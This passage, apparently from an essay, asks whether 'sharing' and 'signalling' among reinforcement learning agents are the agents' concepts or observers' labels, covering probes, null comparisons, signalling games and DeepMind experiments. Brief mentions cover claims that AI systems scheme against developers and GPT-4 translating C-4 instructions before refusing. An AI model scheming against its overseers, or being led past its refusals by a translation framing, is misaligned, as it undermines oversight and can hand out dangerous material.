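# Apparent sharing and communication among reinforcement learning agents, and how to tell whether the concepts are the agents' or the observer's

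## The question and the terms it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer-controlled agents in the same environment through trial and error, using numerical rewards. Observers often describe the trained agents in social terms, saying that they share, trade, signal or talk. Such a description may match something that the agents represent and use when they act, or it may only be the observer's convenient summary of what happened.

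In a recording of a simple grid world, an agent carrying fruit puts half a unit down on its square and moves off. A second agent steps onto the square and picks the fruit up. One viewer calls this sharing: the first agent gave food to the second, perhaps expecting some in return. Another viewer has seen the second agent get in the way whenever the first trades with a third, and thinks the fruit is meant to keep it busy elsewhere. A third viewer notices that the first agent already holds more fruit than it can eat, so it loses nothing by dropping some, and the second agent is simply picking up leftover food. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave all three explanations for food drops in different runs of a single foraging game.

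The recording is consistent with all three viewers' accounts, so watching it again will not settle their disagreement. They disagree about what would have happened under other conditions: whether the first agent would have dropped the fruit with no other agent nearby, whether it would have kept dropping fruit if it never got anything in return, and whether the second agent would have caused trouble if it had received no fruit.

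### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning the designer specifies a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total large. The agent acts by a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for each available action. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy of agent i as π_i(a_i | h_i): the probability of action a_i given h_i, the agent's own history of actions and observations. Training tries to maximise the expected value of

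r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the foraging game γ is 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of the same reward now. A policy that gives up food now for more food shortly afterwards can therefore come out ahead.

Observation is usually partial. In the foraging game, each agent observes only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid centred on itself. The history matters because what an agent observed three steps ago may affect what it should do now.

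The policy is usually a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list it receives. Garbus and Pollack's policies send the observation through image-processing layers, then through a memory layer of 512 units that carries information from one step to the next, and then through layers that output the action probabilities. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change at every step. Testing whether an agent has something like a concept of a trading partner requires examining how its activations depend on its situation and how its actions depend on its activations.

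The weights start out random, so the behaviour is more or less random too. The algorithm runs the policy, records the reward that follows, and adjusts the weights. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the basic rule, which makes actions that led to positive reward more probable and other actions less so. The rule does not refer to reasons. It also cannot strengthen a behaviour that has never occurred, as *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) stresses. Some rough version has to occur by accident first, and the chance of any particular new sequence falls exponentially with its length. An agent choosing blindly among nine actions, the number in the foraging game, picks a given action one time in nine, but a given sequence of five only about once in 59,000 tries.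 A single dropped fruit is therefore little evidence of learning, but a five-step swap that two agents repeat night after night is almost certainly a result of training.

When several agents learn in one environment, each adapts to the others. Behaviour that earned high reward early in training may earn little later because the other agents have changed, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. Johanson and colleagues also point out that their agents begin without knowing what their observations mean, or even that the other moving things are goal-seeking learners. It seems quite possible for two agents to become well adapted to each other without either representing the other as an agent.

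Some design choices affect how much social words such as "giving" and "telling" can mean. In the cooperative setting that Amato covers, all agents receive one joint reward, so an agent has no separate reward to lose by handing food to a teammate. In the foraging game, each agent has its own reward, and a gift can reduce the giver's. The most common training scheme lets the algorithm use information from every agent, although each finished policy acts only on its own observations. Apparent insight into a partner may therefore be a habit learned while training together, with no messages passing between the two. When agents send each other continuous numbers rather than discrete symbols, training can adjust both networks through the channel, which Lazaridou and Baroni argue turns the system into a single large network. It is then much less natural to say that one agent tells another something.

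### What "emergent" means

Researchers call a behaviour emergent when the designers neither programmed it nor explicitly rewarded it. In the foraging game, an agent earns 1 on a step when it eats both kinds of food and 0.1 when it eats only one. The designers added a bonus for gathering and a penalty for standing in the dark, but no reward for giving food away. Similarly, in emergent communication, symbols start out with no meaning or rules of use. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, define emergent language as communication that develops through interaction without explicit pre-programming. Designers can still influence emergent behaviour, and they often build an environment specifically so that agents earn more reward by trading.

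Older work on complex systems ties the word "emergence" more closely to the observer. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. A system passes if the designer describes its components in one language, the observer describes the resulting behaviour in another, and the link between the two is unobvious enough to surprise the observer. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) concludes from this that somebody has to check the observer's evaluation. Emergence still has no agreed definition, and *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds that work in several fields also links it to novelty and surprise.

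Surprise is a poor basis for defining emergence, though. *On Complexity and Emergence* objects that surprise wears off once the observer has learned the new concept, while the system stays the same. But describing an emergent property still requires categories that a description of the parts does not. *Artificiality in Social Sciences* gives the example of temperature, which emerges from the motion of atoms. Temperature is real and very useful for prediction, but no atom contains a representation of it. "Sharing" could likewise be a good word for the pattern that two agents make together, with nothing inside either agent that corresponds to it. Calling the pattern emergent doesn't settle whether the agents represent sharing.

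### Three claims about one behaviour

Reports of sharing or signalling tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The weakest claim is about effect: the second agent eats more because the first one drops food. Comparing how much the second agent eats with and without the drops can support this claim. It can hold even if every drop is an accident.

A stronger claim is that dropping food became common during training because of its effect on the other agent. For example, a fed partner may have given something back, and the resulting reward strengthened the dropping. The same distinction separates a cue from a signal. A cue, such as a footprint, informs others by accident, whereas an agent produces a signal because of its effect on those who receive it. To test a claim of this kind, experimenters can change the environment so that the effect no longer leads to reward,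 train new agents, and see whether the behaviour still appears. They can also check the training record. If agents dropped food just as often before any partner gave something back, return gifts cannot explain how the habit began. A recording of the trained agents is weak evidence here, since quite different training histories can produce the same habit.

The claim about representation is stronger still. It says that the agent's internal state carries information about, for instance, whether a neighbour will give food back, and that the agent drops food because of this information. Success in training does not establish this, because a policy that amounts to "drop fruit when the blue agent stands two squares away at night" might earn just as much reward, and training on reward alone does not favour the richer policy when both earn the same. Lazaridou and Baroni make a parallel point about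 messages, that agents develop a code good enough for the task and that hoping for anything more is wishful thinking. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations gives some indirect evidence, because the crude rule and the richer one would lead to different behaviour when a partner suddenly stops giving food back, but more direct evidence has to come from inside the network.

Writers can move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Garbus and Pollack describe some of the dropped food as bait, and they set out to test whether the behaviour was "a coincidence or intentional". Later, in explaining how exchange arises, they write that there are "no clever agents which intentionally shape the behavior of other agents". The two passages are compatible if "intentional" in the first means only that the drop has a stable effect which training strengthened, but a reader could easily take it to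 mean more.

### Ascribed and represented concepts

An ascribed concept is a description that an observer gives to behaviour, such as "sharing", which the agent need not encode. A represented concept is information in an agent's internal state that tracks something and that the agent uses to choose its actions. Philosophers disagree about what else representation might require, but tracking and use are enough to classify most of the evidence. A concept can be both ascribed and represented if the observer's word describes something the agent represents.

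Tracking a concept and using it need separate tests. To test tracking, researchers train a probe, a small model that tries to predict a chosen concept from the agent's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the agent may ignore it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this gap between what a network encodes and what it uses among the method's standing problems. To test use, researchers carry out an activation intervention, in which they change the activations directly and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a version of this with policies that act through explicit estimates of named concepts. Altering those estimates showed whether a team had learned to coordinate, and which features of the other agents drove the coordination. Because the designers build the concepts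 into such a network, the result is good evidence that the team uses them but rather weak evidence about whether agents would form them unaided.

An agent's representation may also be much narrower than the observer's word for it. "Sharing" covers gifts, trades and losses that nobody bothers to prevent, while an agent might track only that there is food on the next square and another agent beside it. Even a probe that detects this narrower representation accurately does not by itself show that the agent represents sharing.

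Johanson and colleagues raise a more basic worry about looking inside single agents. They write that in multi-agent systems, the representations that matter are spread over the agent, the population, the environment and the training protocol. They may well be right that nobody can explain a market by inspecting one trader. But if the pattern exists only at the level of the whole group, then trade is like temperature, which no single molecule has, and the concept is still an ascribed one for any single agent.

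### Why every measurement needs a null comparison

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found patches of the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because it did not correct for the very large number of comparisons involved.

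*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a well-known neural language model, with its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. When the model processes 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on its activations still predicts their sentiment, positive or negative, better than a trivial baseline. This is possible because the random network scrambles the words of the review without erasing them.

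The same thing could happen with foraging agents. Their observations already list the position of every visible agent and the food it carries, so a probe could probably read "my neighbour has greens" out of a network that has never been trained. Suppose a probe for that concept scores 90% on a trained agent and 88% on a copy with random weights, where a coin toss would score 50%. Training has then added almost nothing. The second measurement is a null comparison, which repeats the analysis where the claimed concept cannot be present, to show what chance or architecture alone produces. Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise only one block of them, or use a partly trained copy of the network. For agents that trade, a copy saved shortly before trading began would be especially informative, because it already moves and forages competently.

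Plain observation needs the same discipline. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers noted the most striking signs and rarely asked how often such signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who at first believed that apes could learn sign language, recorded his chimpanzee Nim systematically. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs, and he asked whether apes might produce signs more or less at random until food arrived. The paper applies this lesson to claims that AI systems scheme against their developers, but it also applies to apparent sharing among reinforcement learning agents. Agents sample their actions during training, so they sometimes drop food by accident, and in a crowded space one of them will pick it up. The baseline for a claim of sharing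 is how often this happens among agents that act at random in the same space.

The comparison also has to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the channel that carries them. Lazaridou and Baroni, citing earlier work by Lowe and colleagues, note that if agents do worse after researchers delete a message channel, this does not prove much about whether they were communicating. The extra network capacity that came with the channel may have helped them learn even if the messages carried no information.

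Beating a random network is still a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well and all pass the test. Interventions can also mislead. Large networks often contain redundant pathways, so researchers may disable one that carries a concept and see no change in behaviour because another takes over. The disagreement about the dropped fruit can therefore recur among people looking at the same activations. An intervention helps when the rival explanations predict different results for it.

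## What would make a concept the agent's own

Defining a represented concept as information that an agent tracks and uses takes a side in an old dispute. Some philosophers think a system has a concept whenever crediting it with that concept is the best way to predict what it does. Others think having a concept depends on the system's internal workings, and that good predictions are at most a hint about them. The two camps can disagree even about a thermostat, and there is much more room for disagreement about an agent that drops fruit.

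### Prediction as the standard

Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the first view. Someone who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which is more laborious. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted reliably from the intentional stance, and better than by rival methods, and that there is nothing more to having them.

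Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) answers the charge that this turns beliefs into useful fictions. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every data point. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a simple rule. Certain clusters of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid much faster than someone who computes every cell, but will occasionally be wrong. Dennett counts gliders as real even though they are not part of the rule. He also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, with different errors, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

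The thermostat is a borderline case for this view because, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices*, the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newtonian physics directly predicts its parabolic path, while someone who treats the stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows that path.

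For the food-dropping agent, the answer depends on which description predicts its behaviour better. Under training conditions, "it gives fruit to neighbours who give food back" may predict no better than "it drops fruit when the blue agent stands two squares away at night", in which case the concept of giving adds nothing. If researchers change the colours and the map and the first description still predicts well, Dennett's standard favours it. Critics object that the standard ignores how the agent produces the behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list. Treating it as an intelligent speaker would predict its replies very well, but most people hesitate to call it intelligent.

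### An internal state that can be wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when a neural network represents a property of its input. A pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

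Systems often carry information they don't use. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but no part of the tree uses that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes this natural information, which is only lawful covariation, from states whose content affects what the system does next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same objection to probes, which may detect information that the system doesn't use.

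The use criterion raises the question of who uses the representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) holds that a symbol X represents Y for Z, where Z must be a person. On this account, a thermometer may represent the temperature only for the person who reads it. By analogy, a successful probe may show only that the activations represent the neighbour's food for the researcher. They would represent it for the agent only if the layers that choose actions read them. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly argues that information in one brain area plays no role in producing behaviour if that area does not make it available to the rest of the system.

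Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Unlike natural information, which is always true, a representation can be false, but we can't judge a state false without some idea of what it is supposed to track. *Use and usability* gives the example of a response to faces that also occurs for objects that merely look like faces. The response to such an object is an error if the task is to find faces, but correct if the task is to find face-like shapes.

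A thermostat does well by all three criteria. In older models, a metal strip bends as the air around it warms, so its shape carries information about temperature. The bending opens or closes the heater's switch, so the device uses that information. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the heater goes off even when the room is cold. This counts as misrepresentation only if the strip's job is to track the temperature of the room, because the strip has correctly registered the temperature of the air next to it. The stricter view therefore does not exclude thermostats, but it limits what they represent. The strip might represent "warm enough", but nothing in the device tracks comfort or the people in the room.

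The third criterion suggests an experiment on the food-dropping agent. Suppose that every blue agent gave food back during training, and that some state in the agent's network becomes active near blue agents and leads it to drop food. Researchers then introduce a blue agent that never gives any back. If the state represents "this neighbour gives food back", it is now false and the drop is a mistake. If it represents "a blue agent is near", it is true, and the agent is following a habit that no longer brings food in return. The first drop fits both readings, but later behaviour might distinguish them, because an agent that tracks giving should stop after several unreturned drops and should start dropping food for a red agent that does give some back.

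*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It agrees with Harding almost exactly about information and largely about use, but argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success or failure, and so need not be among the criteria. It also objects to judging representation task by task, because that makes each verdict less general. These objections may be right as philosophy, but the possibility of error is still useful as an experimental tool for studying apparent sharing, because it distinguishes the concept "blue" from the concept "gives food back".

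### Loaded words, and the cost of refusing them

Comparative psychologists faced the problem of over-interpretation long before computer scientists did. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that an animal's action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. His terrier learned to open a garden gate by pushing its head through the railings again and again until it happened to lift the latch. Morgan had watched this process, but a visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that the dog understood latches. Researchers with access to the training record have the same advantage over someone who sees only the trained agents.

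In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott criticised programmers who name a procedure UNDERSTAND and then credit the program with understanding. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it understood anything. With apparent sharing, observers usually apply the loaded name after training, to something in a recording, but the same test works. If a claim about "gifts" is no longer convincing once the behaviour is renamed "action 7 near another agent", the claim depended on the word. In 2019, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina similarly asked AI researchers to take care with rich psychological terms such as "theory of mind", which carry assumptions from the study of humans and animals.

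Refusing to use these words can also make an agent harder to predict. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a policy network that can play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The short description also gives an observer an easy way to predict the network's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

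Hedged wording doesn't solve the problem either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) quotes researchers who wrote that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and objects that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. Morgan's canon is also difficult to apply to neural networks, because it assumes that people can rank faculties from lower to higher. It is not obvious how to rank two proposed processes that would both run on the same 512 memory units.

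### Signals without minds

Later writers used a model from the philosopher David Lewis to show that communication can be described without mental vocabulary, although it looks like the hardest case because telling somebody something seems to require an intention to tell. In the simplest of the signalling games in his book *Convention* (1969), the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender observes the state and sends X or Y, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, guesses the state. In the version below, both players gain 1 if the guess is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. Neither signal means anything beforehand.

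| What the pair does | In state 1 | In state 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code | sends X, guesses 1 | sends Y, guesses 2 | +1 |
| Opposite code | sends Y, guesses 1 | sends X, guesses 2 | +1 |
| No code | sends X, guesses 1 | sends X, guesses 1 | 0 |

The two codes work equally well, so what X means depends entirely on which one the pair has settled into. In Lewis's account, people keep to a convention because each expects the others to. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed that a convention can form without such expectations. In the two-state game, the sender has an urn for each state, each holding a ball marked X and a ball marked Y. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each holding a ball marked 1 and a ball marked 2. On every round the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it, and the receiver draws its guess from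 the urn for that signal. After a correct guess, each player returns its ball and adds another of the same kind, so an early lucky match makes the same match more likely later. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that the players in this game converge to one of the two perfect codes with probability one.

By then X carries information about the state, the receiver acts on it, and swapping the signals causes wrong guesses. That seems to be enough for communication, at least in its simplest form. But the urns contain nothing about the other player or about communicating.

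In biology, John Maynard Smith and David Harper's *Animal Signals* (2003) distinguishes signals from cues by requiring that a signal evolved because of its effect on others. It adds that the receiver's response must have evolved too, which excludes brute force. A stag that shoves its rival backwards changes the rival's behaviour without signalling anything.

The definition applies to reinforcement learning agents if "evolved" is replaced with "trained". Dropping a fruit may still not meet it when a neighbour comes running, because the neighbour may be responding to the food itself and not to anything the drop indicates. The definition does not require a concept of communication. An agent can therefore pass tests for positive signalling (its messages depend on what it observes) and positive listening (messages change what it does) without representing messages as messages.

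### Does communication need a model of the partner?

In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from almost the same game. Part of the disagreement is over the word "communication", which they use only for something optional, intentional and made of symbols with meanings. This excludes atoms exchanging photons and would presumably exclude the urns too. But they also identify a real difficulty about learning.

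In their version, sending a signal costs the sender something, listening costs the receiver something, and either can opt out. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the sender uses X in state 1 and in state 2, and let q_X and q_Y be the probabilities that the receiver guesses 1 after X and after Y. When both take part, each can expect, before costs,

(p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y)

A perfect code makes this product 1. In the simulations, all four probabilities start between 0.4 and 0.6, so the product cannot exceed 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, at the start. A penalty of 0.1 for communicating is already larger than that. Both agents learn that communicating loses them more than it gains, and they usually stop before chance has produced a code useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

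Lőrincz and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 runs of at most 1,000 rounds each. Agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the cost rose. Agents that estimated their partner's policy and played the best reply to it agreed on a code even when the cost was high. When both agents tried to think two steps ahead, each wrongly assuming the other thought only one step ahead, about half the runs failed.

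These results do not justify the word "necessary". Lőrincz and colleagues list exceptions: a partner that has stopped learning acts as a teacher, and agents that receive the same reward can manage with ordinary methods. The second exception applies widely, because many cooperative experiments give all agents one joint reward. The difficulty that Lőrincz and colleagues describe also depends on a cost that is absent from the urn models.

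The successful "mind model" is also rather limited. Lőrincz and colleagues describe it as access to the partner's reward, but the sender's one-step rule uses only its own cost and running frequencies of how often the partner listens and how it answers each signal. The sender does track its partner's habits and use that information, but the designers programmed the tracking. The simulations show that such tracking helps when signals have a high cost, but they do not show whether a network trained only on reward would develop it.

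### Goals or mechanism?

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They describe a device directly, as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer then applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions under a weighted mixture of goal-seekers, and M_d is their probability under a mixture of devices.

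The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, its move depends only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. If it is described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, usually taking a best step and occasionally a wrong one. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple reactive rule would have got it there.

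The wall-following triangle gave the most useful result for anyone inclined to describe agents in social terms. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains its path far better than any of the four goals does, though a viewer may want to say that the triangle is trying to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, however, and the result depends on which goals were included.

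That dependence is clear when the triangle sets out for one balloon and then turns towards another. If the observer allows for goal-seekers that change goals, the triangle's moves favour the agent description over the device description by a factor of about e³⁴. If the observer allows only for fixed goals, the same moves favour the device description by a factor of about e²⁸. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

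To apply the method to the foraging game, an observer would have to write the list of goals. "Collect as much food as possible for itself" might well predict the drops, since training rewarded roughly that. "Keep the neighbour fed" might predict them better. Either way, the method would select the best goal from the observer's list. AlphaGo's purely reactive network shows that a system can fit a goal description without using an internal representation of the goal.

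### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward and colleagues' definition is more useful for the dropped fruit because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, since she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

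In the formal version the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y held at the values it takes under π

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The last condition removes side effects such as Alice's car. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the foraging game each agent has its own reward, so feeding a neighbour can lie on such a path only through what the neighbour does next. Any intention to feed it would be instrumental, like a coffee-fetching robot's intention to get hold of some beans.

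An agent's utilities and beliefs are difficult to inspect, so researchers also test for intention through behaviour. They fix the outcome in the real environment and check whether the agent changes its policy. They applied this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so the test counts it as having intended to get the coin.

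The test separates the three viewers' explanations of the fruit drops. It checks whether the drops stop when the neighbour is guaranteed to give food back whatever happens, and whether they stop when the neighbour is guaranteed to stay out of the way. If they continue in both cases, the leftover-food explanation looks better. The test can be run on a frozen network or a retrained one. Ward and colleagues define an adapting agent as something that supplies a policy for each changed environment, and retraining in the changed game does supply a new policy. Retraining shows why training favoured the drops, while testing the frozen network shows what its current behaviour depends on.

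Neither version of the test shows that an agent has a concept of sharing. If changed behaviour is enough to show intention, a thermostat intends the room to be warm, because it stops heating when somebody else ensures that the room is warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility only for agents that respond optimally to every change and alter their policy only when this strictly increases their utility. These conditions are demanding for a policy trained on a single foraging game.

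The test also assumes that the observer and the agent divide up the world in the same way. In one of the original trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may instead not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Likewise, "the neighbour is fed" may be the experimenter's way of describing the outcome, while the agent responds only to whether the next square is empty.

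### What general agents must contain

A mathematical result seems to promise more, because it moves from what an agent can do to what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals as input. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's success rate always stays within a fraction δ of the best possible, its policy determines an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. These are the chances P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

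√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an error of at most about 0.07.

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The agent must choose between "pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most k times" and "pull it 100 times and have it open more than k times", and its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more likely option. The researcher raises k until the agent's choice changes, and a change near 70 implies a probability of about 0.7. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed some goals completely. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for agents that look only one step ahead, because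 even an optimal agent of this kind may have learned nothing about the transition probabilities.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the probabilities. They explicitly make no claim that the agent uses them for planning, or about what the agent knows. In Harding's terms, their claim answers the question of information but not those of use and error.

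The original theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption and allows agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes notes that the result holds even where every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, an optimal policy for the goals in the proof moves mostly at random, and only its first choice requires any calculation. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, it need not know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false.

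The foraging agents' discount factor gives them such a time preference. They also take no goals as input, so nobody can offer them the choices that the proof requires. Even for an agent that met the conditions, the method would recover a table of probabilities in which other agents are part of the environment. Suppose the table shows that greens usually appear on the next square soon after fruit is dropped. That entry could reflect a neighbour's habit or a machine that dispenses greens, and a policy could exploit the pattern in either case without any internal state that represents a partner.

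## Reports from watching trained agents

Claims that agents fight, cooperate or invent languages usually start with somebody watching trained agents and describing what they do. The best-known examples come from three experiments, two from 2017 and one from 2019. The researchers measured real changes in behaviour, but they and the press often described those changes in stronger terms than the measurements supported.

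### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of DeepMind agents on a game called Gathering, in which they move around a grid collecting apples. Each apple is worth 1 and reappears after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is "tagged" and disappears for a set number of steps. Tagging earns no reward, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired until the other returns.

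The researchers varied how slowly apples came back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often agents fired per unit of time that both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when tagging removed the opponent for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

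Leibo and colleagues call this rate "aggressiveness" and count low rates as cooperation. The rate includes every shot, even one fired at an empty part of the grid. An agent choosing at random among the game's eight actions would fire on one step in eight, so a rate is hard to interpret on its own. But the researchers trained separate agents for each version of the game, so comparing the rates for scarce and plentiful apples gives good evidence that training favours firing when apples are scarce.

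The agents' firing is much weaker evidence about what they represent. Each agent sees its opponent as red, so a rule like "fire when there is red straight ahead" might be enough to produce it. Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions, according to a 2017 story that TechCentral republished as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*.

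Two more loaded words, "greed" and "fear", come from game theory. Leibo and colleagues treated agents trained with plentiful apples as cooperators and agents trained with scarce apples as defectors, then matched them against each other. Let R be the average total reward for each of two cooperators and P the average for each of two defectors. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector averages T and the cooperator S. Greed means that T > R, and fear means that P > S. Most versions of Gathering that counted as social dilemmas met both conditions. P was larger than S because two defectors kept removing each other in turn, which gave each some time alone with the apples. Both conditions compare rewards, so they can hold whether or not anything inside an agent resembles greed or fear.

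In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose when they increased the group bonus and when they widened the radius. But a wider radius would raise the count even if the wolves moved as before, so the effect of the bonus is better evidence of a change in behaviour. The wolves cooperated either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting until the other arrived. We can't tell from the count whether the first wolf was waiting for its partner or had merely learned to pause near prey.

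Agents with larger networks tagged more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behavior is to learn. Aiming at a moving opponent is harder than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps with tagging in Gathering and with joint hunting in Wolfpack. However, they also suggest that the number of units in the network may be interpreted as "cognitive capacity". SiliconANGLE (2017) reported the Gathering result as meaning that a smarter AI is more likely to be aggressive, and TechCentral called it chilling. Both also reported the opposite result in Wolfpack.

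DeepMind's experiment compared agents trained under different rates of apple supply. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) described a pair of agents that began peacefully and learned to shoot as the pile of fruit shrank, which makes it sound as if the two started attacking each other during a shortage. DeepMind's own post had encouraged this reading by describing what agents learn "as the number of apples is reduced".

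Leibo and colleagues made more careful claims about psychology than those in the headlines. They wrote that their agents have no internal variables directly corresponding to factors such as trust, and that the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Each agent learned as though the other were part of the environment.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a richer world, a physics simulation with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. On each step, every hider gets a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of a game, the seekers cannot move and no agent gets a reward. Agents can grab objects or lock them in place, but they get no direct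 reward for doing so.

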